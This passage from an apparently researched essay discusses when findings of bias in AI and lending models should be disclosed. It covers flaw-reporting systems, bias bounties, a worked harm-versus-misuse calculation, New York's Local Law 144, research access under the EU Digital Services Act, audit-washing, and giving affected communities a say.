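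Longpre and colleagues recognise that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Their system therefore does not store reports by default, and the person who writes a report decides where it goes. But each additional recipient could leak the report. Sharing it widely is worth that risk when a flaw affects many companies' chatbots, but makes less sense for a bias in one bank's private model, where the bank and its regulator may be the only organisations that can repair it.

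The system was still a working demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations when *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced it on 1 July 2026.

### Paying people to find bias

A bias bounty pays outsiders to find and report unfair behaviour, as many software companies pay for reports of security flaws. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found only five such programmes between 2021 and 2024, all run by American organisations as short contests. Twitter, now X, held the first in 2021. Participants had a week to examine a tool that cropped photographs, and five winners shared $7,000. The US Department of Defense offered the largest prize fund, $24,000, for finding biases in a language model. Keith Hoodlet, who won first place, found that the model discriminated against pregnant women.

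Twitter took little risk by revealing how its tool worked, because users had already complained about it publicly and the company had partly withdrawn it. A bank would take a larger risk by inviting strangers to search its lending model for bias. Successful participants would know which group the model treats worst, and one of them could use that knowledge or demand more money to keep quiet. A company can require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, but this also lets it suppress the finding. Twitter and one other organiser allowed participants to publish after a set time. Kucenko and colleagues could not establish the rules for the remaining three programmes.

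Payment rules in contests to find bias affect which groups participants study. Twitter gave more points for harms to larger numbers of people, so participants had less reason to look for biases against small groups, such as transgender people. Winners also tended to have technical backgrounds, even though most of the contests were open to the public.

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a contest in which each participant identifies a group and submits a model that works better for it than the current one, so every finding comes with a repair. The organiser tests the claim on data the participant has not seen. If the new model does better, the organiser uses it for that group and keeps the old one for everyone else. For example, if a group makes up 5% of applicants and the new model cuts the group's error rate from 20% to 12%, the overall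 error rate falls by 0.05 × 8, or 0.4 percentage points. The method also checks that a later repair does not undo an earlier one for an overlapping group.

This could greatly shorten the period between finding a bias and repairing it, which is when publication is most dangerous. But participants can't supply a better model if the data contain too little information about the group. Some lenders are not allowed to use race in credit decisions, so they could not apply a separate model to one race. The organiser would also have to give participants data about real people, or find a way for them to test their models without seeing the data.

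### When publication does more harm than good

An invented case shows how the speed of repair affects the decision to publish. Suppose a bank's model makes 1,000 extra wrongful refusals a month in one group. If the finding stays secret, the bank repairs the model after 18 months. If an auditor publishes it, the bank does so after 6. Publication then prevents

1,000 × (18 − 6) = 12,000 wrongful refusals

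and does net harm only if the misuse it causes is worse than 12,000 wrongful refusals. Misuse that would have happened anyway does not count. The result depends heavily on what the bank would do in each case:

| Assumption | Repair if secret | Repair if published | Wrongful refusals that publication prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 18 months | 6 months | 12,000 |
| The bank acts on a private warning | 9 months | 6 months | 3,000 |
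| The repair removes only 80% of the extra refusals | 18 months | 6 months | 9,600 |
| Without publicity, the bank keeps the model for five years | 60 months | 6 months | 54,000 |
| Publicity starts a legal dispute that delays the repair | 18 months | 24 months | −6,000 |
| The bank never repairs the model | Never | Never | 0 |

In the starting case, the bank wrongly refuses 6,000 more people between publication and repair. If a predatory lender can exploit only these people, and 5% of them take out a harmful loan because of the finding, there are 300 victims. Publication would then do net harm only if each victim suffered more than 40 times as much as a person the bank wrongly refuses. If the lender can also reach 24,000 people whom the bank refused earlier, the same rate produces 1,500 victims, and the threshold falls to 8 times as much. A loan that costs someone their home could easily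 be eight times as bad as a refusal that sends them to another bank.

Publication looks worst when nobody will repair the model, though it may still help people avoid the bank, appeal or sue. If the warning leads one in ten of the people the bank would have wrongly refused to get a fair loan elsewhere, publication prevents 100 wrongful refusals a month, or 1,800 over 18 months. A modest amount of misuse could outweigh that benefit. An auditor who expects no repair might therefore do better to warn the group directly, or to take the finding to a court or regulator that can stop the bank from using the model.

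The auditor can also use the calculation to decide whether to give the bank advance notice. Suppose the auditor waits three months before publishing. If the deadline prompts the bank to start work immediately, it still finishes the repair in month 6, and outsiders have three months to exploit the finding instead of six. If the bank does nothing until publication, it finishes in month 9, and the delay causes 3,000 more wrongful refusals. Advance notice therefore makes sense when an owner has a record of prompt repairs, but not when it has ignored earlier warnings.

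Real cases fit more than one row of the table. The companies in *Gender Shades* released new versions after two to six months. But British police inspectors found that the national face recognition system was still biased nearly a year after the public learned of the problem.

Adding up harms in this way leaves out who gains and who loses. Most of the benefit may go to people who never learn that they avoided a refusal, while a few others lose their savings. It also leaves out the effect on other banks, which may check their own models after seeing a competitor in the news. If auditors routinely kept findings secret, owners would have less reason to look for bias or repair it.

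### Laws that compel publication or access

Auditors and owners can't always choose who sees their findings. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated tools used in employment decisions, public disclosures, and notices to candidates and employees, according to AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*. The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Employers must publish a summary of the results, and the city's rules require figures for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law therefore compels employers to publish some of the findings that a hostile reader might want.

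The city does not require an employer to repair or stop using a tool with poor results. It therefore compels publication without guaranteeing repair, which is the main benefit of publication in the calculation above. Lawmakers rely on embarrassment, lawsuits and other discrimination laws to pressure employers to act.

The New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has committed to adopting most of the comptroller's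 recommendations. Better enforcement would give researchers more published audits to check for misuse.

The EU's Digital Services Act restricts access to platform data but favours publication of the findings. To study risks such as discrimination, approved researchers can request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. National authorities check that applicants are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. Researchers must also commit to making their results free to the public. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025.

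This access doesn't cover banks, hospitals or benefits offices, whose decisions may matter more to people than what they see online. The data may also be too poor for a reliable audit. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of two models, one predicting whether people would reoffend and the other whether they had healthcare coverage. They compared what auditors could learn from summary statistics and from individual records with or without the model's decisions. They found that common ways of removing or disguising personal details could greatly increase the errors in auditors' estimates of the gaps between groups.

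The Digital Services Act requires platforms to anonymise or disguise personal data unless this would make the research impossible. Data altered in this way may still allow an audit but make it inaccurate, which could clear a model that treats a group badly.

### Misuse as an excuse for secrecy

An organisation that wants to hide a biased model can use the risk of misuse as an excuse. The bank in our example could say that publishing its audit would endanger the people it wrongly refuses. The claim might be true, but withholding the audit would also help the bank avoid bad publicity and lawsuits.

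Zaccour and colleagues warn of "audit-washing", in which weak audits make an organisation look accountable. An organisation can release poor data, take credit for being open and leave outsiders unable to see the disparities. It could cite concerns about misuse as a respectable reason for this. Companies can also withhold permission to test their models, as Cattell and colleagues point out, or threaten legal action against researchers who publish damaging results.

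Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that disclosure can make companies behave more fairly, because some change their practices to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. They also caution that transparency can do harm if it reveals sensitive information, and that it may not prevent bad practices if people have no means of redress. They favour more disclosure, but in a measured form.

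An owner that withholds a finding for fear it will be misused against the group should be in a hurry to repair the model, because the repair removes both the danger of misuse and the wrongful decisions. A bank that cites misuse but sets no date for the repair is probably protecting itself. The owner should also be able to say who could exploit the finding and what they would learn that they could not easily learn already. A general statement that the information is sensitive is not enough, because it would justify hiding almost any audit.

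Someone other than the owner should judge the claim. Cattell and colleagues propose independent adjudicators for disputes about whether a flaw exists, and these adjudicators could also decide whether to delay publication. They could allow a delay of, say, three months and require new evidence for any extension, because a delay with no end date could easily become permanent.

### Giving affected groups a say

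The people a model treats badly have the most at stake in a release decision, but under the methods described so far, auditors, owners and regulators mostly make that decision. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that affected communities should be able to influence a system's objectives before anyone uses it, not just report harm afterwards. They note that the EU's AI Act encourages some organisations to involve affected groups when assessing how a system affects fundamental rights, but only "where appropriate". Their proposal concerns the design of systems and audits, but the same reasoning applies to publication.

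In a workshop that Kucenko and colleagues describe, queer participants worried that taking part in bias bounties could expose someone's sexuality, and that companies would control both the process and what happened to the results. The researchers who ran the workshop concluded that bounties could not be effective unless communities owned them. A community that ran its own bounty could decide which reports of harm to reward and when to publish findings.

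A less ambitious change would be to include a trusted community organisation in coordinated disclosure. An auditor could tell both the organisation and the bank about the bias at the same time. The organisation could spend the notice period preparing advice on appeals, finding honest lenders and warning members about predatory ones. It could also tell the auditor whether early publication would do more good than harm, and argue for or against any extension the bank requested. It would need funding, because many small charities lack the skills to read a statistical audit.

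Many subgroups, such as women under 25 who rent their homes, have no such organisation. Auditors could instead interview a sample of people from the subgroup, without naming the bank, and ask what they would want to know and what they would fear. This would be slower than consulting one organisation but would show disagreements that a single representative might hide.

A community organisation could also have its own reasons for secrecy or publicity, such as protecting the group's reputation or raising money. Giving it an absolute veto would let a few leaders withhold information that individual members need. It may be better to give the organisation a formal right to be heard and require the adjudicators to explain any decision that goes against its advice.
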